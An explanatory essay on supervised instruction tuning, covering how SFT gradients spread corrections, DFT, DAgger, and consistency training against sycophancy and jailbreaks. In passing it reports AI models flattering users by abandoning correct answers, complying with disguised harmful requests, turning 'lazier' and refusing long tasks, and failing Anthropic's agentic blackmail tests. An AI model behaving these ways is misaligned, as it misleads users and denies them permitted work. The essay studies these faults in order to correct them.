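# Supervised instruction tuning as a way to stabilise language models: how fast its data can be updated and how far its corrections carry

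## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Supervised instruction tuning trains a language model on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, so that the model learns to produce responses of that kind. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that responds to instructions. When the assistant misbehaves, someone writes the answer it should have given, and the developer trains the model on that answer.

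A common criticism of this second use is that new examples take a long time to make and that what a model learns from them stays close to the examples. The model would then give steady answers only where somebody has already thought to correct it. The terms "stable", "domain" and "generalise" are loose enough that two people can agree with this criticism and mean different things.

### How developers make an assistant

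In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of varied text. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review. A base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it treats a question as text to continue. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "What is the capital of France?", the base version may write "(2 points)", because the question looks like a line from an exam paper. Newer base models behave the same way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small Ministral 3 model treating an instruction as text to complete.

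Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on identifying which texts a model saw in training, describes SFT as keeping the same objective as pre-training, which is to predict the next piece of text. Only the text is different, and there is far less of it. Nobody could write enough examples to train a model from scratch, as CSET points out, so SFT always builds on what the model learned in pre-training.

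Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on many kinds of instructions. Just as fine-tuning on Shakespeare's plays produces a model that writes like Shakespeare, developers hope that fine-tuning on thousands of different instructions will produce a model that follows instructions in general. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, divide each training example into an input, an output and a template that states the task. In one example, the template is a request for the sentiment of the product review that follows, the input is a happy customer's review, and the output is "Positive".

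A demonstration is one prompt paired with the response the model is to imitate. Demonstrations can teach conduct as well as skills. Suppose a model has been inventing drug doses. A demonstration to correct this might pair the prompt "What dose of colistin should a newborn with kidney failure get?" with the response "I don't know the right dose for a newborn with kidney failure, and a guess could do harm. Please ask a hospital pharmacist." The developer would collect many such demonstrations, with different drugs and patients, and train the model to reproduce the responses.

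In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained on people's comparisons of answers, or from a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is right. Many developers add preference tuning between SFT and RL, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response without a separate reward model. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a checking program teaches judgement. The pairs matter because, as CSET notes, developers cannot use standard SFT to show a model what to avoid.

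In RL, the "policy" is the model under training, and on-policy data are training examples written by the model itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses on-policy RL instead of DPO so that the reward acts on what the model produces and not on a fixed set of stored preferences. Demonstrations for SFT usually come from people or from another model, but a developer can also sample answers from the model being trained, keep the good ones and fine-tune on those, which is still SFT.

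The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes SFT, then preference tuning, then RL. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of models saved after each stage, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran RL before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that received RL straight after pre-training, with no SFT. Instruction tuning is therefore usually the first stage of post-training but rarely the only one, which makes it hard to attribute a finished assistant's steadiness or faults to it alone.

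### What "stable" means

*AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (Pathak and Kumar, December 2025) states the criticism briefly. It defines a stable model as one that gives consistent, logically ordered and accurate responses when it receives the same or a similar instruction again, and lists four ways a model can fall short of this. The right-hand column applies each to the drug-dose case.

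| Fault | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic divergence: the meaning of the answer shifts between equivalent prompts | The model admits ignorance when a nurse asks "what dose" and names a figure when she asks "how much" |
| Hallucination: the model fabricates a claim and presents it with confidence | It gives a dose that no source supports |
| Reasoning breakdown: the answer is illogical or contradicts itself | It states a dose per kilogram, then a total that does not fit the baby's weight |
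| Session drift: quality declines over a conversation | It declines to guess at first and supplies a number twenty messages later |

This definition puts two different properties under one word. A model that invented the same wrong dose every time would be perfectly consistent and would still hallucinate, and a correction that cures one fault may leave the other alone. (Engineers also use "stability" for something else altogether, namely whether an RL run collapses partway through. Verma has a whole part on that. It is not the sense meant here.)

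### The sentence and its support

Pathak and Kumar argue that RL from human feedback is expensive, needs many experts and does not hold up when operating conditions change. They say supervised instruction tuning has the same limitations, in that it "slows down the data update cycle and generalisation into new domains is limited". The data update cycle is the process from noticing a fault to releasing a model trained on new examples that address it. The quoted sentence appears in the section on the paper's motivation without a citation, although the nearby sentences on human feedback have them.

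The experiments do not fill the gap. They compare a model with instruction tuning only, a model with RL from human feedback, and a model trained with Pathak and Kumar's own pipeline, in which small models flag unstable answers, people check the doubtful cases, and further training uses the verified labels. The tests use TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and similar synthetic exercises, and longer dialogues on subjects such as medicine. Pathak and Kumar reworded each TruthfulQA question in five to ten ways and measured how much the answers varied. On their index, where lower is steadier, the instruction-tuned model scored 0.41, the model with human feedback 0.33 and their own model 0.18. Factual accuracy was 72, 81 and 92 per cent respectively.

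None of these figures measures time. The paper lists "faster model correction cycles" among the pipeline's benefits but does not report how long a cycle took before or after. It also does not test the pipeline on a new domain. The only inputs it describes as unseen are new paraphrases, and Pathak and Kumar call it an open question whether their approach would work in specialised fields where knowledge changes quickly.

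The gain is also hard to interpret. By their account, they ran a baseline test, collected the prompts the model got wrong, trained it on corrected labels, and then retested it partly on the original test set, so some of the improvement may come from memorising the test. Their training also included supervised fine-tuning, so if the improvement is real, it may be partly due to the method criticised in the sentence, applied to better-targeted examples.

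Pathak works for OWOW Talents Inc, and Kumar works in applied AI at Business Optima. OWOW recruits data annotators; one of its job adverts seeks people to mark up text and tables in PDF documents. OWOW would therefore benefit if people believed that stable models need a better annotation process. This is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't suggest that the claim is false.

Others without that interest have raised similar concerns. CSET lists the cost of writing and curating text among the limits of SFT, and warns that no fine-tuning method guarantees how a model will behave in untested situations. So the criticism deserves a better test than it gets in the paper that makes it.

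### The criticism as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. A correction by examples holds only near the examples.
2. New examples take long to produce.
3. The uses of a deployed model keep moving away from the examples.

Therefore instruction tuning alone cannot keep a model stable.

A rough inequality shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *r* be how far from the examples a correction still holds, *T* the time a new batch of examples takes to arrive, and *v* the speed at which uses drift. Between one batch and the next, uses move a distance *vT*, and the model stays within its corrections as long as

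*vT* < *r*.

Nobody can measure these quantities on a single scale, so this is a picture and not a model to fit. It shows that no premise is enough on its own to support the criticism. A slow cycle is tolerable if corrections reach far, narrow corrections may be good enough if the cycle takes a day, and one thorough batch would last if uses stood still. Hardly anyone would dispute that generalisation is imperfect or that data cost money, but the criticism holds only if corrections are narrow *relative to* the drift that builds up while the next batch is being prepared. The picture leaves out sudden jumps. When a company connects its chatbot to customers' email accounts, uses change overnight, and even a fast cycle can only repair the damage afterwards.

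The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. A developer who adds RL, or filters that block bad outputs, may get a stable product without refuting it. But the conclusion gives no reason to prefer another kind of training unless that kind does better on the same premises, and Pathak and Kumar attribute "the same limitations" to RL from human feedback.

### Four kinds of new domain

An input can differ from the training examples in several ways, so the distance *r* is not a single quantity. This is true of the model that learned, from the colistin demonstration and others like it, to admit when it does not know a dose.

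The mildest change is new wording for the same request. For example, a parent writes "how much colistin for my baby, her kidneys arent working", with no apostrophe and no clinical vocabulary. Pathak and Kumar tested unseen paraphrases of this sort.

In a new task, the model does a different job on the same subject. For example, a ward manager might ask for a one-page leaflet on colistin for the parents of newborns, which would normally give a dose. Lou and colleagues distinguish unseen tasks from unseen instances of a task, and they present generalisation to unseen tasks as the great promise of instruction tuning. But that promise concerns skill, and the model may write a clear, well-ordered leaflet without having seen a demonstration of one, yet still include an invented dose. Its skill would then have carried over without its corrected conduct. Evidence that one carries over is therefore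 not evidence that the other does, and much of the dispute over whether instruction tuning "generalises" comes from treating them as a single thing.

Testing on a new subject keeps the question-and-answer format but moves away from medicine. For example, someone might ask what load a particular steel beam can bear, or when a minor court ruling took effect. The model may have learned to admit ignorance in general or only about drugs, since the demonstrations fit both equally well.

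In a new setting, the model runs as an agent, using software tools to carry out a job over many steps. A hospital has asked it to clear a queue of prescriptions, and the form requires a dose. Writing "I don't know" would not help anyone. The equivalent behaviour is to look up the dose or pass the case to a pharmacist instead of entering a plausible number. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind at Anthropic. The safety training for Claude 4 was mostly chat, and serious failures appeared in tests where the model had tools. Most of that training was RL from human feedback, so the gap is not limited to training on demonstrations.

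Real cases combine these changes. The prescription queue is both a new setting and a new task, and its entries use wording that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A test that makes all these changes at once can show that a correction failed, but not which change caused the failure.

### Transfer and retention

All four kinds concern transfer, a change in behaviour on inputs unlike those in training. A developer also needs retention, which means that the model keeps the abilities and habits it had before the correction. For example, the corrected model should still be able to state the ordinary adult dose of paracetamol, translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet.

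A correction can do well on transfer and badly on retention, or the reverse. It might affect only the model's answers about colistin and leave everything else intact, which is poor transfer with full retention. Or it might spread to leaflets, steel beams and prescription queues, but also to paracetamol, so that the model disclaims knowledge it has. This is good transfer with poor retention, yet a test that counted only admissions of ignorance would rate the second model higher. CSET mentions a somewhat similar public case. After an update in late 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have become "lazier" and more often refused to finish long tasks, until a later update seemed to fix the problem.

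## How training on examples changes a model

A model uses the same parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, to produce every answer. Training on one demonstration changes those parameters, so it also changes the answers to other prompts. How far a correction carries depends on which other answers change and by how much.

### The loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For SFT, the developer supplies a prompt *x* and a response made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *yₙ*. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

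*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)]

The vertical bar means "given", so *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) is the probability that the model assigns to the second token of the response after the prompt and the first token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The minus sign makes the loss large when the model gives the response a low probability. Engineers call this loss the negative log-likelihood and average it over all the demonstrations. If the colistin response begins with "I", that token adds 2.3 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.1 when the probability is 90%.

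The sum leaves out the tokens of the prompt. Most developers "mask" them in this way because the user will write the prompt and the model only has to answer it. Without the mask, part of every update would train the model to imitate nurses' questions, and if the prompt were long and the answer short, most of the training signal would come from the prompt. The prompt still affects the update because every probability in the sum depends on it.

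During training, the model also predicts each token after the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never after its own, a practice known as teacher forcing. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how training on one example affects a model's other outputs, notes that this differs from deployment, where the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens.

### The gradient

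Before it produces probabilities, the network computes a score for each token *k*, called a logit and written *z*ₖ. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Take a single position where the demonstrated token is *y*. Its contribution to the loss is

−log *p*ᵧ = −*z*ᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

To see how training changes the logits, differentiate this with respect to *z*ₖ. The first term gives −1 if *k* is the demonstrated token and 0 if it is any other. The second gives exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), which is *p*ₖ again. So

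∂*L*/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ − *t*ₖ

where *t*ₖ, the target, is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target, and training moves the logits in the opposite direction.

Suppose that after the colistin question the model gives "Give" a probability of 60%, "The" 30% and "I" 10%, and the demonstration begins with "I". The gradient is then 0.6 for "Give", 0.3 for "The" and −0.9 for "I". A training step raises "I" strongly and lowers the other two in proportion to how likely they were. It lowers "Give", which would have introduced an invented dose, but it also lowers "The", which could have begun a good answer such as "The right dose is not known", because the gradient does not distinguish dangerous alternatives from harmless ones. The gradient also shrinks as the model learns. Once "I" has reached 90%, its gradient is only −0.1.

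### Why a correction reaches other prompts

Training can change the logits only through the parameters. Let *J*(*x*) be the table of slopes that gives, for prompt *x*, how much each logit moves when each parameter moves. One training step on *x* changes the parameters by −η*J*(*x*)ᵀ(*p* − *t*), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. On another prompt *x*′, the logits then move by approximately

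Δ*z*(*x*′) ≈ −η *K*(*x*′, *x*) (*p* − *t*), where *K*(*x*′, *x*) = *J*(*x*′) *J*(*x*)ᵀ

*K* measures similarity. It is large if the parameter changes that move the output on *x* also move the output on *x*′, and close to zero if the two outputs depend on unrelated changes. The error on the trained prompt drives the update, and *K* determines how much that update affects the output on another prompt. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this breakdown of a training step to study language models. The full version also includes a factor that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and it sums the contributions of every token in the demonstration.

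Ren illustrates the effect with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network became more likely to answer "4" when given an image of a 9, while its answer to an image of a 0 hardly changed. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, and it was also more similar by the network's own measure. This mistaken spillover faded in later training, presumably because the 9s in the training set corrected it, but a prompt that resembles nothing in the training set gets no such correction.

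Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model answers question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B. In the drug-dose case, training on a response that refers a nurse to the hospital pharmacist might lead the model to send a parent at home to a hospital pharmacist too.

### A worked example

*K* is a large matrix, but a single number is enough to show its effects. This number, the similarity, is the fraction of the shift on the trained prompt that also occurs on another prompt. The natural unit for the shift is log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a change in logits adds to it directly. A probability of 10% is −2.2 in log-odds, and 90% is +2.2.

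Suppose the model gives the wanted answer 10% of the time on every prompt, and training raises that rate to 90% on the prompt in the demonstration, a shift of 4.4 in log-odds. The similarities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Similarity | Shift in log-odds | Chance of the wanted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colistin question in the demonstration | 1 | 4.4 | 90% |
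| The same question in a parent's words | 0.6 | 2.6 | 61% |
| The prescription queue, handled as an agent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 15% |

The model still fails about four times in ten on the reworded question, and its behaviour on the agent task has barely changed. A developer who tested only the trained prompt would think the fault was fixed.

Training more on the same demonstration helps very little. To lift the agent task to 90%, the trained prompt would have to shift by 44. Training would stall long before that, because each step depends on the error, *p* − *t*, and at a shift of 44 the error on the demonstrated answer would be less than one part in a billion billion. Varied demonstrations do better. Ten that have nothing in common with one another, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the agent task, would contribute 0.44 each, for the full 4.4. Ten near copies would not reach that total, because learning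 the first removes the error on the other nine.

This linear approximation holds for one small step, but real training takes many, and the similarities change along the way. Ren accepts that the terms it leaves out can matter over a long run, and relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking of other examples by how strongly they respond stays roughly stable. In the digit network, the ranking stayed stable although the size of the effects changed a lot. Ren's language-model experiments used models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

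A developer cannot judge the similarity from the wording of two prompts, because it depends on how the model processes them. Calculating it takes a lot of computing power. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same breakdown only to the first token of the response, and approximates even that to fit in a graphics processor's memory.

The 15% figure for the agent task may also be too high. The calculation assumes that the wanted answer is the same on every prompt, but the prescription queue requires an action, not the words "I don't know". A training step that makes those words more likely doesn't make the action more likely unless the model already represents the two as the same kind of thing. Whether it does depends mostly on its earlier training.

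### The response without the reason

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens, so a model that admits ignorance in general and one that does so only about drugs can have the same loss on the colistin demonstrations. Training tends to make the model rely on whichever feature of the prompt is easiest to learn given its existing parameters, which may not be the one the demonstrator intended. Examples where the model should answer, such as a question about the adult dose of paracetamol, rule out some of the wrong features, but only those that someone anticipated.

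An obvious remedy is to write the reasoning into the response. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that training on long written reasoning makes a model learn the causal structure of a problem instead of surface correlations. A 2025 experiment by Kang and colleagues, cited in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is too strong. Kang and colleagues varied how many of the SFT examples contained a wrong answer followed by a correction. The trained models learned to write fluent passages of self-checking, but they turned wrong answers into right ones only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, whatever the mix of examples.

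Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how such a loss counts tokens. An attempt at a problem may take hundreds of tokens, but the decision to accept it or try again takes only a few, so the decision gets very little of the training signal. Their argument is theoretical and treats SFT as similar to a penalty for straying from a reference model. If they are right, the same applies to a long agent transcript where the only step that matters is the decision to call the pharmacist.

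### Extra weight on unlikely tokens

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, locate another weakness in the gradient. They rewrite SFT as if it were RL, with a reward of 1 if the model's answer *y* matches the demonstration *y*\* exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is then the average, over the answers the model would write, of

−(1 / *p*(*y* | *x*)) × [1 if *y* = *y*\*, otherwise 0] × ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)

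where ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make *y* more likely. The last two factors are ordinary RL. The first is the peculiarity of SFT, an extra weight that grows as the demonstrated answer becomes less likely. At a probability of 50% the weight is 2, and at 1% it is 100.

Wu and colleagues say this makes the gradients excessively large and the training unstable. But the gradient on each logit, *p* − *t*, never exceeds 1 in size, however unlikely the token. The imbalance is relative, in that tokens the model would hardly ever have chosen account for far more of the training update in SFT than in RL. Many of these will be matters of phrasing, where the demonstrator wrote "hence" and the model would have written "so".

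Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the extra weight by multiplying each token's term in the loss by the token's current probability. This changes the upward push on the demonstrated token's logit from 1 − *p* to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under plain SFT | Push under DFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
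| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

To test it, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and averaged each test score over 16 runs. The starkest result was on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 6.68 per cent before training, 2.48 after plain SFT and 8.56 after DFT. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the model solved about 2, 0.7 and 2.6 problems respectively. Its average over all five mathematics tests is more reliable evidence. Plain SFT raised that average only slightly, from 21.25 to 23.62, while DFT raised it to 37.15. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probability were mostly connecting words and punctuation, which fits the idea that plain SFT trains models too much on phrasing.

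These gains were measured on mathematics tests after mathematics training, so they provide little evidence about correcting a model's conduct, for which DFT may even be the wrong tool. A developer corrects a model because it rarely does the right thing, and DFT weakens training on responses the model rarely gives. If "I don't know" starts at a probability of 10%, DFT cuts the initial push towards it to a tenth of that under plain SFT, and at 1% to a hundredth. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Plain SFT raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They concluded that DFT tends to reinforce answers the model was already likely to give and suits tasks close to the model's existing abilities.

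Yu and colleagues criticise weighting tokens by probability alone, because an unlikely token may be a quirk of style or the whole point of the lesson. They describe several alternatives, including RankTuner, which also accounts for how spread out the model's other options are and gives more weight to an unlikely token when the model gave a different token high probability. Two other methods in the survey take opposite approaches, one training only on tokens to which the model already gives high probability and the other only on tokens with the highest loss. Evidently nobody has settled how to weight a demonstration, and a rule that works for mathematics may be harmful for a correction.

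### States nobody demonstrated

A demonstration covers only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A pharmacist demonstrating how to clear the prescription queue reads each baby's weight correctly, so no example starts with a misread weight already on the form. If a model trained on these examples misreads a weight, it has to continue from a situation it was not trained on.

Robotics researchers know this problem well from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert. Let ε be the chance that the learner errs at a step when it is in situations the expert visited, and *H* the number of steps in the task. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. If a wrong step costs at most 1, then

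learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *H*²ε

The bound includes the square of *H* because the learner has *H* chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε, and after that mistake up to *H* steps can go wrong because the learner is in unfamiliar situations. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the damage does grow with the square of the length.

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step while it follows the demonstrated path, the chance that it has left the path is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%, after 5 steps and 63% after 100. If it never returns to the path, about 37 of those 100 steps go wrong on average, compared with 1 if each error stayed isolated. The same model may therefore look reliable in a short exchange and fail at a long task, even though its error rate in situations like those in its training examples is unchanged.

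More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space, by copying a human player. Adding more of the player's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the learner copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the planning program had never been.

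Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train again, and return to step 2.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled moments, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. In theory, with enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *H*, the extra cost grows with *u* × *H* × ε instead of *H*²ε. Here ε is the error on the situations the learner itself visits, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement is large when mistakes are easy to undo, because *u* is then small. It disappears when *u* is as large as *H*, which can happen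 if one slip ruins everything that follows. A wrong dose that has already reached the ward is closer to this second case. The proof also assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks do not have, so DAgger can guide the training of language models but its guarantee does not cover them.

How far this applies to language models depends on the task. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words letter by letter, where the previous guess is only a small part of the input, and accuracy rose only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A one-paragraph answer to a nurse may be a similarly mild case, since the question remains in the model's input throughout, whereas an agent's own actions make up a growing share of its input.

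Kang's result on self-correction suggests that language models are not good at recovering from their own mistakes after SFT. This may be because of how SFT weights tokens, or because the corrections in the training data repair someone else's mistakes and the model makes different ones. Reweighting the existing examples might fix the first problem, but the second requires the developer to collect the model's own errors and have them corrected. SPOT, a method that Yu and colleagues describe, partly does this by having a stronger model repair faulty steps with as few edits as possible.

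### Why short reach means repeated collection

DAgger extends the reach of a correction by collecting more data, which it must do in rounds. The expert cannot label every situation in advance, because the situations depend on the learner's behaviour, which changes with retraining. For example, once a developer corrects the misread weight, the agent may get far enough to submit duplicate orders, which no earlier version had the chance to do. The loop would soon end if corrections reached far enough for one round's labels to cover most of what the next version encounters, but if they reach only similar situations, every new version needs labels of its own.

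So two premises of the criticism, that corrections hold only near the examples and that new examples take long to produce, are connected. Weak transfer means more rounds of data collection. In the inequality *vT* < *r*, a short reach *r* therefore also lengthens the wait, because a correction that needs several rounds takes several times *T*. A language model may need more or fewer rounds than the kart's fifteen, but as an illustration, fifteen rounds take about two weeks if each takes a day, and nearly four years if each takes three months.

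## What it takes to correct a behaviour with examples

The number of rounds of examples a correction needs depends on what the developer counts as corrected. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to side with the user, is a good test case. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM models for opinions on statements with no correct answer, such as political ones. The models tended to follow the user's view, and both larger size and instruction tuning made this worse.

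### Three grades of correction

Suppose a developer collects prompts in which users state a political view and ask for the model's own, writes balanced answers, and trains the model on these examples. A *local* correction works on prompts like those in training, so new users with other political views also get balanced answers. A *robust* correction also holds when a user rewords the prompt or presses the point, for instance by insisting over several messages that any sensible person would agree. A *general* correction holds when the task, subject or setting is new.

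Now a user asks the corrected model for 17 × 24. It correctly answers 408. The user replies that he is an accountant and got 418, and the model apologises and agrees. Wei and colleagues similarly found that models agreed with simple addition sums they could recognise as wrong if the user endorsed them.

The developer's tests would not have revealed this. A political question of this sort has no right answer, so the model can stop flattering by declining to take sides. To resist the accountant, it has to keep to a fact despite an objection. As with the colistin demonstrations, two rules fit the balanced answers equally well, "don't take sides on contested questions" and "don't let the user's opinion move the answer", and testing on ten thousand new political questions would not show which one the model had learned. The developer could truthfully report that flattery had almost vanished on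 held-out questions, and readers would mistake a local correction for a general one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ask researchers to state whether "held-out" means new questions or new kinds of pressure.

The tests also need to include cases where the user is right, because a model that never changes its answer would pass every test in which the user is wrong. If the model had said 418 and the accountant had correctly said 408, the model should have changed its answer.

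### From a fault to a retrained model

A developer who wants a general correction should start with a general description of the fault. "The model flatters people about politics" leads only to political prompts, while "The answer changes with the user's opinion, although nothing relevant to the question has changed" also covers a user disputing a sum. The description of a good answer matters too, because it usually includes requirements beyond the correction. The appendix to *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), an OpenAI project, includes instructions for people rewriting answers in an encyclopaedic style, with no first person, contractions or feelings, a length of 100 to 400 words and a closing summary. A model that imitates such answers will pick up their style as well as their content.

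Correcting a behaviour also takes prompts that elicit the fault from the model being trained, since the model learns little from prompts it already handles well. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with.

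Each prompt then needs a better response, written by a person or a model. To correct flattery, some of the responses should concede the point when the user is right.

The developer usually mixes in ordinary examples so that the model does not learn to treat every message as an attempt to sway it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) combined 10,000 corrective examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They paired the ordinary instructions with answers the model had already given, so half of the training examples were not meant to change its behaviour.

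Training may take only one pass over the data, but the developer has to choose the step size, or learning rate. Irpan and colleagues tried several rates and ranked the resulting models by the harmonic mean of two scores, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* measures resistance to the fault and *b* measures usefulness. A model that refuses everything scores 1 on resistance and 0 on usefulness, which gives it an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.

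Testing should cover all three grades and the abilities the model had before the correction. For a model that learned its conduct in chat, Anthropic's tests of whether an agent resorts to blackmail count as another kind in this sense. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design corrections and tested those corrections on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. The gains did not generalise when the agents optimised on only one benchmark.

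The developer also needs a control model that is trained further without the correction. Chua and colleagues trained one on its own answers to ordinary questions and found that this alone made it somewhat less inclined to follow a user's suggestion. Without that comparison, they would have attributed this effect of further training to the correction.

### Three early corrections

PALMS was an attempt to bring GPT-3's answers into line with a stated set of values by fine-tuning it on about 80 examples. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflict in GPT-3, describes the target as American English judged by American and international human rights law, and notes that the evaluation reported toxicity scores. It also says the process took a lot of labour, time and money. The number of examples can hardly explain this. People had to agree on the values, draft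 and revise the answers, and judge the model's output, and a developer with different values would have to do all of this again.

OpenAI worked on a much larger scale for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To correct GPT-3's general way of responding rather than a single fault, people wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, most of them composed by the hired writers and the rest submitted by customers. The finished models followed explicit constraints more reliably and gave answers that people judged more appropriate. But they had also been trained with RL on human comparisons, so the improvement can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Training of this broad kind does not seem to remove flattery either, since Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased it in PaLM.

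Wei and colleagues therefore wrote a program to produce the corrective examples. It takes public language-processing tasks with known answers, adds a user's opinion that has no bearing on the truth, and sets the correct answer as the target. Developers can generate as many examples as they want with little extra effort. The training tasks differ from both the political questions and the sums, so researchers can use those to test whether the correction generalises. However, the method needs a correct answer for every example, which rules out questions nobody has labelled. Irpan and colleagues add that it does not make the model consistent on questions it would get wrong even without the user's opinion.

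### Consistency training

Chua and colleagues found a way to do without correct answers. They take the model's own answer to a plain question as the target for the same question with a misleading cue attached:

1. Ask the model a plain question *x* and save its answer *y*.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", to make a new prompt *x*′.
3. Train the model by SFT to give *y* in response to *x*′.

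The model learns to answer as if the cue were absent. Nobody checks whether *y* is correct, so the method trains for consistency rather than accuracy. Of the four faults on Pathak and Kumar's list, it addresses semantic divergence most directly.

Chua and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cue in training was always a user's suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The tests used different sets of questions and added eight other cues. For most cues, the figures below show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and swapped options, they show how often the model changed its answer.

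| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

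The correction carried over from one kind of pressure to others, so it was not just local. The "Are you sure?" test comes closest to the accountant's objection, because the user casts doubt on an answer that was correct. After training, the model still changed its answer about one time in six. The correction did little against bad arguments, which the model tends to copy into its own reasoning. It had no effect beyond the control when two options swapped places, a test with no added text to ignore. The cues were new, but the tests stay close to the question-and-answer format, so they do not show how the model would behave as an agent.

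Corrections carried over better to untrained cues when the examples were varied. When Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion and varied its place in the prompt, the untrained cues kept 63 per cent of their influence on average. With a single wording, they kept 80 per cent.

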